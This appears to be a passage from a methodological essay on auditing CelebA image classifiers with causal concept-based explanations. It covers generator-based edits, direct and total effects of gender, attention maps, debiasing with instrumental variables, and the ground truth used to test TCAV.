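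StarGAN and encode-and-flip give similar estimates at 99/1 (0.523 and 0.513), but both may be too low. In the tests with known answers, encode-and-flip gave only about half of the true effect at 99/1. Either it works much better on faces, or StarGAN also underestimates the effect. StarGAN's estimates also come from comparing real photographs with edited ones, so they may share encode-and-flip's weaknesses.

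### When the generator is confounded

A generator learns what "blond" looks like from photographs in which most blond people are women. If it adds makeup when generating blond hair, the measured effect of blond hair includes the effect of makeup. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge this problem with the example of a generator that adds cars when generating bicycles. They expect their method to reduce confounding but probably not remove it.

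StarGAN's training makes such errors possible. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes how attribute classifiers check whether an edited picture shows the requested attributes, while another part of the training rewards StarGAN for being able to restore the original. If the classifier for blond hair responds partly to makeup, StarGAN can score better with the classifier by adding makeup. The reward for restoring the original doesn't prevent this, because StarGAN can remove the makeup when it restores the picture.

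Bjøru and colleagues discuss the same risk with age. A generator trained with only the label Young may learn to add grey hair when it makes a face older. Adding a label for grey hair makes it more likely to learn to change the two separately. But an unlabelled attribute can still change along with a labelled one, and its effect will then be attributed to the labelled attribute.

They also warn about training the generator and the classifier on the same dataset, which they did themselves. The generator may then reproduce the correlation that the audit is meant to detect. Suppose a gender classifier uses makeup and ignores hair colour. A generator that has learnt to add makeup along with blond hair would make hair colour look important, and the edited pictures would look natural because the combination is common in CelebA.

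More photographs of the same kind would not solve this. *Counterfactual Image Editing* (2024) proves that even with labelled photographs and a diagram of which attributes cause which, we generally cannot determine what a picture should look like after an edit. Suppose dimples are unlabelled, and half of dark-haired people and half of grey-haired people have them. One generator leaves dimples unchanged when it turns dark hair grey. Another removes dimples from people who have them and adds them to people who don't. Both produce dimples in half of the grey-haired faces, so they match the data equally well, but only the first changes hair colour alone.

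Goyal and colleagues propose two checks on a generator:

1. Treat the class label itself as the concept. Changing it should have a large effect on a reasonably accurate classifier. If it doesn't, the generator may be too weak to show the class.
2. Add a random label that has nothing to do with the pictures. Its effect should be close to zero.

Goyal and colleagues report both checks for coloured handwritten digits, measured as the average absolute change over ten class probabilities. The maximum is 0.2, because a complete switch from one digit to another changes two of the ten probabilities by 1. The first check gave 0.152 and the second 0.003. They say failing a check suggests the estimate is substantially wrong, but passing doesn't show it is right.

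The second check can't detect the makeup problem, because a random label isn't correlated with anything the generator could add by mistake. A harder check would use a concept that is correlated with other attributes but known to have no effect, like colour in the 90/10 bars. For CelebA, an auditor could train a classifier on photographs with everyone's hair covered, then change the hair colour in test pictures and cover the hair in those too. Any remaining effect would have to come from other changes to the face.

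### Counting changed predictions

Bjøru and colleagues measure how often a change in a concept is enough to change the prediction. Their measure, the probability of sufficiency, is

$$P\big(\hat y_{do(A=1)} = 1 \mid A=0,\ \hat y=0\big),$$

where $A$ is the attribute and $\hat y$ the prediction. It considers only pictures without the attribute and with the opposite prediction, and gives the share whose prediction would change if they had the attribute. A consistent but small shift in probability can leave this share at zero.

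One study trained two CelebA classifiers, for Young and Attractive, with accuracies above 80%, and used StarGAN to edit 2,000 test images. Among people classified as young, adding grey hair changed the prediction to old in 31.8% of cases, adding glasses in 0.2%, and removing makeup in none. Editing the person to look old changed it in 97.2% of cases.

Grey hair changed the age classifier's prediction for 58.0% of 519 men and 18.1% of 986 women. Bjøru and colleagues caution that the pictures with grey hair were of comparatively poor quality, which may have contributed to one of the changed predictions they examined. The figures are good evidence that the edits affected the classifier, but weaker evidence about the effect of hair colour alone.

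When an attribute affects others, their method also uses a causal model of the attributes. In the model for the age classifier, age influences grey hair and glasses. For one woman classified as young, they generated four older versions, covering every combination of grey hair and glasses. The version with neither grey hair nor glasses was still classified as young, but the other three were classified as old. The causal model gave those three a combined probability of 0.121, so that was the probability that ageing her would change the prediction. If the attributes were independent, she would keep her dark hair and gain no glasses, and the probability would be 0.

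This causal model depends on judgement. The researchers used a language model as an expert to help decide the direction of the causal arrows, and they required age and gender to be independent although the two are correlated in CelebA. For this woman, other causal models that fit the same data and arrows would give values between 0.121 and 0.138, so the remaining choices matter little in her case. Bjøru and colleagues note that the value can range from 0 to 1 for rare combinations of attributes.

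The attractiveness classifier allows a direct comparison with TCAV. The table shows the results for arched eyebrows among people classified as unattractive. The sufficiency figures are for people labelled Young.

| Change to the eyebrows | Women: share reclassified as attractive | Men: share reclassified as attractive | Women: TCAV score | Men: TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add arched eyebrows | 3.4% | 0.3% | 0.995 | 0.977 |
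| Remove arched eyebrows | 8.5% | 21.4% | 0.011 | 0.011 |

According to TCAV, moving towards arched eyebrows raised the "attractive" score for nearly everyone, and moving away lowered it. The edits suggest that removing arched eyebrows raised the score more often than adding them. TCAV counts even tiny increases, which may explain some of the contrast, but it can't explain why removing arched eyebrows changed the classifier's label to "attractive" for a fifth of the men. Bjøru and colleagues suggest that correlated attributes influenced the TCAV scores.

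The edits could also be at fault. Adding a 5 o'clock shadow turned 13.9% of the women from "unattractive" to "attractive", and the stubble itself seems unlikely to be the reason. Bjøru and colleagues mention a side effect that might explain it. CelebA's age label has only two values, so StarGAN tends to move people towards a typical young or old face. Someone close to old may come out younger, even when the edit was meant to change only the eyebrows. Several other edits changed no predictions, so this side effect can't be equally strong in all of them. One could measure it by passing each face through StarGAN with its labels unchanged and counting how many predictions still change.

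### Diffusion models as editors

StarGAN dates from 2018, and newer work mostly uses diffusion models, which create a picture by removing noise in many small steps. Penzel and Denzler (2025), in *Towards Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, used one that follows written editing instructions. By increasing the weight of the instruction, they made a face's hair gradually greyer, and recorded the classifier's output at each step. Their score is the average size of the change per step:

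$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left|\nabla_x f(I_{x_i})\right|,$$

where $I_{x_i}$ is the picture at step $i$. A score of 0.01 means that the output changes by an average of one percentage point per step. To rule out noise, they compare the score with 10,000 versions in which the steps are in random order.

They present this as an extension of the causal concept effect to gradual changes. An age classifier might predict an older age as brown hair turns grey, then a younger one as it becomes platinum blond. Comparing only the first and last pictures would miss this rise and fall in predicted age.

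Penzel and Denzler tested the score on three networks that classified cats and dogs. One learnt from ordinary photographs, another from photographs in which all the cats were dark and all the dogs light, and the third from photographs with these colours reversed. The biased networks correctly classified only 46% and 48% of test pictures with the opposite colours, so they clearly relied on fur colour. When Penzel and Denzler changed the fur colour of one animal, both biased networks changed their predictions and the unbiased one did not. But the scores were almost the same, at 0.0109 and 0.0110 for the biased networks and 0.0099 for the unbiased one, so the changed predictions were much more informative than the score for this animal.

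Penzel and Denzler then trained eight kinds of network to predict CelebA's Young label, each once from random starting values and once from a version pretrained on ImageNet. After every pass through the training data, they measured how sensitive each network was to changing the hair of one young person in the test set to grey. For all eight kinds, the pretrained network was more sensitive to the change. In a DenseNet121, sensitivity rose and fell sharply during training, although the network classified the original photograph correctly after every pass. The measured effect of a concept therefore applies to a particular network at a particular point in its training. Because the experiment used only one face, it can't show whether the average effect over many people fluctuates as much.

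Other researchers search for the important concept instead of choosing one beforehand. In *Diffusion Counterfactuals for Image Regressors*, Ha and Bender (2025) choose a target age and adjust a photograph until a network that predicts age gives a value close to the target. Editing pixels changed less of the picture, while editing a diffusion autoencoder's compressed representation gave better pictures and allowed larger changes. Such a search can find attributes that CelebA doesn't label, such as jaw shape. But if the new face differs in its hair, skin and glasses, the search doesn't show which difference changed the prediction.

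*GIFT* (2024) collects many such pairs of pictures, uses language models to describe the differences and summarise them as possible explanations, then edits images to measure the causal effect of each one. *Explaining in Diffusion* (2025) uses a vision-language model to list many properties, then uses diffusion edits to find the most influential. Both reduce the risk of testing the wrong concepts, but their measurements still depend on each edit changing only the intended concept.

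The usual measures of edit quality are not good tests of whether an edit also changed a correlated attribute, such as makeup. In *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026), a separate classifier recognised the target attribute in 97.9% of the edited CelebA pictures, and identity preservation, measured with a face-recognition network, was 94.5%. These are good results for realistic editing. But face recognition is meant to identify people with or without makeup, so a high identity score doesn't rule out added makeup.

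Another common check is to reverse an edit and compare the result with the original image. *Causal-Adapter* (2025), which adapts a pretrained diffusion model to make counterfactual images, did much better on this check than an earlier diffusion method when editing glasses, smiles and open mouths. However, a generator could still pass if it adds grey hair when making a face older and removes it when making the face younger.

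Even current image editors don't reliably make the requested change. *Inversion-Free High-Dimensional Counterfactual Inference* (2026) compares several on CelebA's test set for Young, Male, No Beard and Bald. A classifier checks the edited images for the requested attribute, and each method gets an F1 score, which combines missed attributes and false detections into one number between 0 and 1. Only two methods scored above 0.4 on all four attributes. One of them, *Causal-Adapter*, also altered the pictures more than FlowEdit, a competing method. Its perceptual distance from the originals was 0.119–0.246, compared with 0.055–0.124 for FlowEdit on the attributes that FlowEdit could change.

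An effect near zero can therefore mean that the classifier ignores baldness or that the edited people still have hair. An auditor should check which it is before drawing a conclusion, preferably by looking at a sample of the edited pictures. A baldness detector trained on CelebA is less suitable because it may mistake other features for baldness.

### The same people with and without makeup

Using real photographs of one person avoids the need for a generator. John, Balasubramanian and Jawahar (2021) did this in *Canonical Saliency Maps* to test a 98.4% accurate gender classifier trained on CelebA. They had first covered small parts of many faces and averaged the resulting loss of confidence at each position on a standard face. The corners of the eyes mattered most, although they had expected the mouth, jaw and cheeks to. They suspected that the classifier had learnt to use eye makeup, because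 the celebrities in CelebA wear so much of it.

As with the lipstick maps, covering a region can't separate the effect of makeup from that of the shape beneath it. The researchers therefore collected a few photographs from the internet of the same people with and without eye makeup. The classifier's confidence in "male" fell for every man when he wore makeup. Its confidence in "female" fell for women without makeup, but by less. In some cases the prediction changed, especially for men of East Asian origin. One woman's two photographs received "female" confidences of 0.98 and 0.06.

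Comparing photographs of the same person with and without eye makeup gives better evidence that a CelebA gender classifier uses makeup than the correlation between makeup and gender does, because the person's face stays the same. A shift from 0.98 to 0.06 is also too large to dismiss as noise in the classifier. But the photographs may differ in more than eye makeup. People who post such pairs often change their hair, expression, lighting and camera angle, and may wear lipstick or foundation in only one picture. The researchers also chose the photographs themselves, and their sample is too small to estimate an average effect.

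John and colleagues conclude that eye makeup has a significant effect on the classifier. The photographs support a slightly weaker conclusion, that something that changes when people put on makeup has a large effect on some predictions. A controlled photo session could show whether the makeup itself is responsible. Penzel and Denzler similarly photographed toy animals on a turntable so that only the viewing angle changed. For makeup, a fixed camera could photograph the same volunteers before and after each product, with the same lighting, hair and expression. The difference in the classifier's predictions between two successive pictures would then be the effect of eyeliner or lipstick alone, without a generator that might add other changes.

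## Confounder, mediator, proxy: what it would mean to change gender alone

A volunteer can remove eyeliner between two photographs, but nobody can change only their gender that way. To test whether a CelebA classifier for Attractive or Blond Hair uses gender, an auditor must first decide what a change of gender would change in the picture. Beards, makeup, hairstyles and jaws all differ between men and women, and each has a different causal role in producing the photograph.

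### A causal graph for a CelebA photograph

A causal graph is a set of variables with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. For a CelebA photograph, a small one could have these arrows:

- from age to grey hair and to baldness
- from gender to makeup, lipstick, beards and baldness
- from all of these visible attributes to the image
- from the image to the classifier's output

Age confounds the relationship between grey hair and baldness because it causes both. Suppose half the people are older, and that 20% of the older people are bald and 40% have grey hair, while both figures are 2% among younger people. If baldness and grey hair are unrelated within each age group, 37% of bald people have grey hair, compared with 19% of everyone else. The association disappears when the auditor compares people of the same age.

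Makeup is a mediator. Gender influences whether someone wears makeup, which changes the image, so part of gender's effect on the image passes through it. Comparing only people without makeup therefore removes part of the effect that the auditor may want to measure, whereas holding a confounder such as age fixed removes an association between age and gender that neither one produced.

Lipstick is a proxy for the Male label, because the two so rarely occur together that a classifier can use the absence of one to predict the other. An Attractive classifier trained without the Male label can therefore still sort faces by gender. Lipstick is also a mediator in the process that produced the photograph, because gender influences whether a person wears lipstick, which in turn changes the image.

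### Associations that come from who was photographed

Some associations in CelebA may exist only because the dataset is limited to people whom the media chose to show. Suppose half of women and half of men are older, so age and gender are unrelated in the population. If the media publish photographs of 10 in every 1,000 younger women, 3 in every 1,000 older women and 6 in every 1,000 men of any age, then 77% of the photographed women are young but only 50% of the photographed men are. Age and gender are then associated among the people photographed, although neither influences the other and they have no common cause.

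This is selection, because the graph has arrows from both age and gender to "appears in the media", and CelebA includes only people who do appear there. The numbers are invented, but Park and He cite research on films that found a similar pattern. Major female characters are mostly in their twenties and thirties and become rarer with age, while major male characters remain on screen later in life.

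Park and He also grouped CelebA's attributes by their correlations. Male was in a group with facial hair, signs of ageing, body size and neckties, and Young was in another with makeup and smiling. The grouping can't show how much of these correlations comes from selection, how much from the way men and women dress, and how much from the annotators. Adding more celebrity photographs wouldn't help, because the same selection would apply to them.

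### Total and direct effects

Suppose a classifier for CelebA's Attractive label gives women higher scores than men. It receives only pixels, so gender can affect its output only through visible cues. "Does it use gender?" could then refer to the total effect, which is the change in the output when gender and the cues change together, or to the direct effect, which is the change when gender changes but the auditor holds the cues fixed.

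Take an invented classifier whose probability of "attractive" is 0.3 for a face without lipstick and 0.8 for a face with it, whatever else the picture shows. In a version of CelebA with equal numbers of men and women, about 80% of women and 1% of men wear lipstick. If gender is the reason for this difference, the total effect is

$$E[f \mid do(\text{woman})] - E[f \mid do(\text{man})] = (0.3 + 0.5 \times 0.80) - (0.3 + 0.5 \times 0.01) = 0.395.$$

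With lipstick fixed at a value $\ell$, the direct effect is

$$E[f \mid do(\text{woman}, \ell)] - E[f \mid do(\text{man}, \ell)] = 0,$$

because a man and a woman who both wear lipstick get 0.8, and without it they both get 0.3.

The total effect shows whether the classifier will favour women as they usually appear in such photographs. Someone deciding whether to use the classifier on a dating site would want this number. The direct effect shows whether the classifier distinguishes between men and women by anything other than lipstick, which is more useful to an engineer trying to find the cause.

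The direct effect depends on which cues the auditor holds fixed. Suppose the classifier also subtracts 0.1 for a heavy jaw, which 70% of men and 20% of women have. With only lipstick fixed, the direct effect is 0.1 × (0.70 − 0.20) = 0.05. It returns to zero if the auditor also holds the jaw fixed. If she fixes every visible cue, the picture cannot change, so the direct effect is zero for every image classifier, however strongly it favours women. A report of "no direct effect of gender" therefore means little without a list of the cues held fixed.

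The terms come from cases in which gender has its own causal path to the outcome. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, discuss the best-known case, graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university accepted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, but the gap vanished within departments, because women applied more often to departments that were harder to get into. Department choice is the mediator. The controlled direct effect is the effect on admission of changing only the sex on the form when every applicant is sent to the same department, say mathematics. For the natural direct effect, applicants choose their departments as they normally would, and again only the sex on the form changes.

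A face classifier's input is a photograph, which has no separate entry for sex, unlike an admissions form. Park and He trained a different kind of model, which predicts CelebA's Attractive label from the other 39 labels, including Male, and never receives a photograph. For that model, changing Male while keeping the other 38 labels fixed is well defined and can change the prediction. Park and He avoid interpreting the model's attributions as causal effects of the traits themselves.

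Their analysis of the Attractive labels also shows why a single number may not be enough to describe the direct effect of gender. Women receive the label more often overall. But compared with a youthful, feminine set of attributes, a set associated with ageing and masculinity reduces the odds of the label much more for women than for men. If a classifier reproduces this pattern, the direct effect of gender will differ between faces with youthful cues and faces with ageing ones.

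One might think that only the direct effect is a proper causal effect, because only it holds everything else equal. Leavitt (2026), in *Which Effect of Race?*, a preprint on experiments about racial discrimination, argues against this. Write $y(z, v)$ for a decision-maker's response to a file that gives a person's race as $z$ and other traits as $v$. Any contrast

$$y(1, v) - y(0, v')$$

is a causal effect on that decision-maker, whether or not $v$ and $v'$ are the same. Setting $v = v'$ gives the all-else-equal effect. Choosing traits according to how common they are in each group gives what Leavitt calls the within-race effect, and holding some traits fixed while others vary gives something in between.

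The choice can change a finding. Leavitt reanalysed an experiment on whether Hispanic voters favour Hispanic candidates and found an all-else-equal effect indistinguishable from zero but a positive within-race effect. Both estimates came from the same randomised experiment, so the difference came from the question, not the quality of the data. Nobody randomly assigned lipstick or beards to the people in CelebA, so an auditor would have to create the contrast by editing pictures.

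### The argument that gender cannot change alone

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann raise the more basic objection that the direct effect of sex, as causal graphs define it, rests on a mistaken idea of what sex is as a social category.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's argument starts with modularity, the assumption that each arrow in a causal graph stands for a separate mechanism that can be changed without affecting the others. Separating direct from indirect effects requires this assumption. In a graph with arrows from sex to department choice and to career plans, modularity implies that removing those arrows would leave sex itself and its other effects unchanged. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann call what supposedly remains "sex-on-its-own", and they deny that this is the category at issue when people worry about discrimination.

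They use religion to explain why. Suppose a graph has an arrow from "Catholic" to "attends Sunday Mass" and another to "believes the Pope is infallible". An individual Catholic may skip Mass, but if all Catholics went to synagogue on Saturdays instead, Catholicism would no longer be the same religion, and we would have no reason to expect the category to have the same effects. Attending Mass partly makes the category what it is, so the relation is constitutive, not causal. A cause comes before its effect, whereas the parts of a thing exist at the same time as the thing. They note that removing a hydrogen atom from a water molecule doesn't show how water behaves without it, because the result is a hydroxide ion.

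Hu and Kohler-Hausmann also give the example of an admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes. This is irrational and perhaps unkind, but it isn't the same kind of discrimination as rejecting women, because nobody expects people with attached earlobes to study certain subjects or take certain jobs. If society did sort people this way, the same rejection would be morally different. They conclude that the social pattern around a trait is part of what makes acting on it discriminatory, so removing the pattern to isolate the trait also removes what made the trait matter.

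Applied to CelebA, the argument is that makeup, beards and hairstyles are part of what it means to be a man or a woman in these photographs. When a man and a woman both wear no makeup, its absence still means something different for each, because a bare face is ordinary for a male celebrity and unusual for a female one. It would therefore be a mistake to call the remaining difference between them "the effect of gender alone".

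I think the argument succeeds against that description but doesn't prevent the measurement. A trained classifier is a fixed function of pixels, so its output for an edited photograph doesn't depend on what lipstick would mean if all men wore it. An auditor can therefore measure the difference $f(x') - f(x)$, whatever gender is. Modularity matters again when someone uses that difference to predict what would happen in a changed society, or how a classifier trained on photographs from that society would behave.

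Leavitt replies differently, arguing that membership in the racial categories the preprint considers depends on actual or presumed descent, not on the traits associated with it. A White man arrested in a mostly Black neighbourhood is unexpected but still White, so the combination is atypical but not meaningless. This reply is harder to apply to CelebA. Annotators judged the Male label from appearance, so the label has no criterion beyond the visible cues, and changing enough of those cues would also change the label annotators would give.

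### Changing one cue at a time

An auditor can avoid the dispute by not claiming to change gender. She can report what happens when she adds lipstick, removes a beard or lengthens the hair, with a separate figure for each. Each figure has a clear meaning that doesn't depend on a theory of gender. Leavitt traces this approach to Sen and Wasow, who described race as a bundle of sticks and proposed studying one stick at a time.

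She shouldn't choose one cue to represent the rest. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) used several kinds of cue to signal the same demographic group to language models, and found that average outcomes differed depending on the cue. The results for race and gender were similar. The cues were text, but there is no obvious reason why lipstick and a beard should be more interchangeable in a photograph.

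Measuring each cue's effect separately can also miss an effect that needs several cues. For example, a classifier might label a face "woman" when it has at least two of three cues: makeup, long hair and no beard. For a bearded, short-haired man without makeup, changing any one cue leaves the label the same, but changing all three together switches it. Testing pairs of changes would reveal this. Three cues form only three pairs, but CelebA's 39 non-target attributes form 741, so in practice the auditor has to choose which to test.

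### Bald women and the overlap problem

An auditor needs enough images of both bald men and bald women to compare them. Statisticians call this requirement overlap, meaning that each value of the attribute being compared must occur in each group that the comparison holds fixed. In CelebA's training set, only about 14 of some 94,500 images without the Male label are labeled Bald.

Even if all 14 photographs really showed bald women, they would be too few for the auditor to learn much from. If a gender classifier labeled 10 of them "man", the true rate at which it gives that label to photographs of bald women could plausibly be anywhere from 45% to 88%.

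It's also doubtful that most of the 14 images show bald women. At the error rate Wu and colleagues found, about 170 of the training images without the Male label would show men. If about 5.4% of these men were labeled Bald, the same rate as for other men in CelebA, they would account for about nine of the 14 images. The error rate comes from a small sample, and annotators may be less likely to mistake a bald man for a woman, so nine is only a rough estimate. Some of the remaining images probably show women with hair, because the Bald label is often wrong.

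The shortage affects the classifier as well as the auditor. A network that predicts "man" for every bald head and one that uses only the face could give the same output on every training image except these 14. Their accuracy would then differ by less than 0.01 percentage points, so training would barely favor either one.

Testing a network on an edited photograph of a bald woman can show how that network responds, but another network with the same accuracy may extrapolate differently. An auditor should therefore repeat the test on several separately trained networks before describing the result as typical of CelebA classifiers.

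Lipstick has much better overlap. The training set includes several hundred images of men with lipstick and roughly 19,000 of women without it. These are still different people, so comparing them doesn't replace editing the same image. Zaigrajew and colleagues point out that natural datasets lack pairs of the same picture with and without a concept.

### What attention maps suggest about unlabelled causes

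If the labels don't include a relevant attribute, an auditor may still be able to see which part of the face a classifier responds to. *Attention IoU* does this with GradCAM, a method that uses gradients to produce a map of the regions that contribute most to an output. The researchers scale each map so that its values add up to one, then compare two maps $M_1$ and $M_2$ with

$$\frac{\langle M_1, M_2 \rangle}{\left\| \tfrac{1}{2}(M_1 + M_2) \right\|^2}.$$

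The numerator multiplies the maps position by position and adds up the products. The denominator squares the values of the average map and adds them up. The result is 1 for identical maps and 0 for maps that don't overlap. Comparing an attribute's map with the map for Male gives the heatmap score, and comparing it with an outline of a facial feature gives the mask score.

They validated the method on Waterbirds, where they could control how often the background matched the bird. As the match rose from 50% to 100%, the mask score for the bird fell from 0.72 to 0.42, and accuracy on the worst-performing group fell from 0.81 to 0.21. The score fell by 42% and the accuracy by 74%, although they describe the two declines as almost exactly proportional. The score does move in the right direction, but that is weaker validation than proportionality would be.

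On CelebA, they trained networks to predict the attributes and compared each attribute's map with the one for Male.

| Attribute | Correlation of its predictions with those for Male (absolute value) | Heatmap score with Male |
|---|---|---|
| Wearing Lipstick | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Mustache | 0.51 | 0.90 |
| Eyeglasses | 0.26 | 0.86 |
| Blond Hair | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| Wavy Hair | 0.37 | 0.65 |

The lipstick map covered the eyes, eyebrows, nose and hair as well as the mouth, in nearly the same proportions as the map for Male. One would expect this if the network recognised lipstick partly by recognising women. For Mustache, the score was 0.94 among women and 0.82–0.84 among men. The researchers take this to mean that the network relies heavily on gender to rule out a mustache on a woman, and less so for men's faces.

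A map shows which part of the face a network uses, but not which feature it uses there. Eyeglasses, for example, has a high score although glasses are only weakly related to gender. To explain this, the researchers trained one set of gender networks only on people with glasses and another only on people without them. The map for Male covered the eyes for people without glasses and the mouth for people with them. They concluded that gender and glasses involve different features in the same place. The other scores could have the same ambiguity, but the researchers ran this check only for glasses.

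Blond Hair and Wavy Hair have similar correlations with Male but different heatmap scores. The researchers retrained the networks on subsets in which the correlation between each attribute and Male ranged from −0.5 to −0.1. The score for Wavy Hair followed the correlation closely, while the score for Blond Hair did not change significantly. They suggest that an unlabelled confounder connects blond hair with gender, and that methods that rebalance the dataset may therefore struggle with this attribute.

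The experiment supports the negative finding that the labelled correlation doesn't explain the Blond Hair score. The inference to a hidden confounder is less secure. A network might use the eyebrows because their colour predicts hair colour well, and the map for Male also covers the eyebrows. The overlap would then stay the same whatever the correlation with gender, and no confounder would be needed to explain it. An auditor could test this by changing eyebrow colour in a set of photographs and recording the Blond Hair score.

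Even if an unlabelled attribute is responsible, it may not be a confounder in the sense of a common cause. Hair length is a plausible candidate, and earlier work mentioned in the paper found it to be an unlabelled source of bias in CelebA. If women tend to have longer hair, and annotators notice blondness more easily when they can see more hair, then hair length is a mediator between gender and the Blond Hair label. Holding hair length fixed would then remove part of gender's total effect on the label, not a spurious association.

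### Using the target label to correct the concepts

*Debiasing Concept-Based Explanations with Causal Analysis* (Bahadori and Heckerman, 2021) uses a tool from economics, the instrumental variable, to try to remove the influence of unlabelled confounders without identifying them. Suppose motivated students study more and would get better marks anyway. A lottery for free library passes can serve as the instrument that isolates the effect of studying, because it changes how much people study but has nothing to do with their motivation.

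Bahadori and Heckerman use the target label as the instrument. In their model, the target $y$ produces the true concepts $d$, and a hidden confounder $u$, such as the lighting or the background, distorts the recorded concept labels $c$:

$$d = f_1(y) + \varepsilon, \qquad c = d + h(u).$$

The confounder also affects the image, and $\varepsilon$ is random variation. If $u$ and $\varepsilon$ are independent of $y$, then averaging the concept labels within each class leaves

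$$E[c \mid y] = f_1(y) + \text{constant},$$

which no longer varies with the confounder. The method replaces every picture's concept labels with these class averages, trains a network to predict the averages from pictures, and then predicts the target from the network's estimates. Bahadori and Heckerman say that the corrected labels can also be used to compute TCAV scores.

They tested the method on simulated data and, using 200 species and 312 concepts, on the bird photographs that Heidemann and colleagues later used. In the simulations, an ordinary bottleneck model stayed biased however much data it was trained on, and the correction brought the estimates closer to the true concepts. When the confounder and the target affected separate directions, the corrected estimates matched the true concepts almost perfectly, given enough data. When the directions were not separate, the average correlation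 with the true concepts stayed below about 0.3 even after correction.

For the birds, the model's top five guesses included the correct species for 49.3% of pictures, up from 39.5%. Some individual corrections are convincing. An annotator had marked a pelagic cormorant as having a green back, apparently because of reflections in the picture. The corrected model gave 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, close to the species average of 0.12. Such examples are evidence that the method repairs unreliable annotations, but they are weaker evidence about confounding, since averaging within a species would remove ordinary annotation errors too.

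The correction would do harm if applied to a CelebA gender classifier. The target has only two values, so each concept has only two class averages. Every man, bald or not, would get a corrected Bald label of about 0.054, and every woman would get about 0.00015. For Wearing Lipstick, the averages would be about 0.01 for men and 0.80 for women. All the corrected labels are then rescaled copies of the Male label. Their pattern vectors all point in the same direction as the one for Male or in the opposite direction, so at the last layer every attribute that is more common among men gets the same TCAV score as Male.

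The assumptions also fit CelebA poorly. Age influences baldness and grey hair, and selection probably relates it to gender, so it isn't independent of the target. The model also assumes that the target produces the concepts, which produce the image. That order is reasonable for a bird's species and plumage, but it is reversed for Attractive, because annotators chose the label after looking at the image.

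### Putting the attributes in causal order

A bottleneck model can also include a causal graph. In an ordinary one, every concept feeds directly into the target. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* warns that this can mislead a reader: if "smoker" and "cough" both contribute to a diagnosis of lung cancer, someone may conclude that treating the cough would reduce the risk. The paper's alternative arranges the concepts and the target in a graph and predicts each one from its direct causes. It builds the graph in three steps:

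1. A search algorithm looks for graphs that fit the correlations among the labels. It leaves an arrow without a direction when the data fit both directions equally well.
2. A language model, with access to relevant documents, chooses a direction for each of these arrows or deletes the connection as spurious. The researchers ask it ten times and take the most frequent answer.
3. The bottleneck model learns to predict each variable as a weighted sum of its direct causes, with weights that small networks choose for each picture.

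In the CelebA experiment, the target is Mouth Slightly Open. A sensible causal order would put Smiling before it, since people often open their mouths when they smile, and before High Cheekbones, since smiling raises the cheeks. The labels alone can't establish this order. Suppose half the people smile, and that 75% of those who smile and 20% of the others have an open mouth. The opposite order predicts the same number of pictures with each combination of the two labels if 47.5% of people have an open mouth, and about 79% of those and 24% of the others smile.

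The two causal directions predict different results when someone intervenes. If smiling opens the mouth, then making everyone open their mouths leaves the share of smiling people at 50%. If the arrow runs the other way, the share rises to 79%, and the model would predict that patients who open their mouths for a dentist are more likely to smile as a result. With this second direction, correcting a wrong value for Smiling would also leave Mouth Slightly Open unchanged, because a correction affects only the variables that come later in the order.

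A model with a reversed arrow could predict just as well as one with the correct graph, so accuracy may not reveal the mistake. The paper proves that the model can approximate any function whatever its graph, because the weights for each picture can carry information that the arrows leave out.

The correct direction of the arrow between gender and lipstick depends on whether the gender variable means the person's gender or the Male label. For the people in the photographs, an arrow from gender to lipstick makes sense, and a language model asked about the two would probably choose it. But lipstick may have influenced the annotators who assigned the Male label, so for the label the arrow can run from lipstick to Male. Correcting the value for Wearing Lipstick changes Male only if the arrow runs in this second direction.

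## What counts as ground truth when explanation methods are tested

A causal graph can describe how gender, makeup and baldness are related in a photograph, but not which of them a particular network uses. To check an explanation method's report that a gender classifier relies on baldness, researchers need to know what the classifier relies on, and nobody can read this directly from the network's weights. Some researchers use correlations in the dataset as ground truth instead. Others build networks whose reliance on an attribute they can measure separately.

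### Neckties and blond hair

Aslam and colleagues used correlations in the data as ground truth. They trained networks to separate blond people from everyone else in CelebA, and noted that about 99.35% of the blond people don't wear a necktie. They reason that a network may learn neckties as a shortcut, so neckties should get a low TCAV score for the blond class. They report results for the non-blond class, where the same reasoning predicts a high score. The table gives average scores at five layers of each network. An asterisk marks a score that failed the significance test.

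| Network | Pattern vector, all five layers | Separator vector, four earlier layers in order | Separator vector, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 1.000 | 1.000, 0.960, 1.000, 0.967 | 1.000 |
| DenseNet121 | 1.000 | 0.941, 0.988, 0.521\*, 0.452\* | 1.000 |
| Inception-v3 | 1.000 | 0.871, 0.917, 0.875, 0.533\* | 1.000 |

They concluded that both kinds of vector had found the right direction, and that pattern vectors deserve as much trust as separators.

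This follows only if neckties and hair colour are correlated, the networks have learnt to use the correlation, and a faithful explanation must show that they did. The correlation exists, but the 99.35% figure makes it look stronger than it is, because few people wear neckties, whatever their hair colour. In the training set, 92.7% of all people wear none, as do about 91.5% of people who aren't blond. The correlation coefficient between blond hair and neckties is only about −0.11.

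Aslam and colleagues give no evidence that the networks learnt the shortcut, and the label counts suggest that it would have helped them little. About 1.3% of people with neckties are blond, compared with 16% of people without. "Not blond" is the better guess for both groups, so knowing only whether someone wears a necktie doesn't improve accuracy. A necktie could help in doubtful cases, such as light brown hair, but the hair is visible in the picture and is a far better guide to hair colour.

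Gender accounts for most of the correlation. About 17% of the men in the training set wear a necktie, almost no women do, and 94% of blond people are women. If blond men wore neckties as often as other men, about 1.1% of blond people would wear one, which is close to the actual 0.65%. A network that learnt to treat masculine faces as less likely to be blond could therefore get a high necktie score without responding to neckties.

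The pattern vectors would have produced the expected result at the last layer even if the networks ignored neckties, because the TCAV score there depends only on which group of pictures has the higher average class score. Suppose a network recognises hair colour perfectly, responds to nothing else, and gives a non-blond score of +4 to people who aren't blond and −4 to people who are. The average score is 3.9 for people with neckties and 2.7 for people without, so the TCAV score is 1 in practically every sample of 200 pictures.

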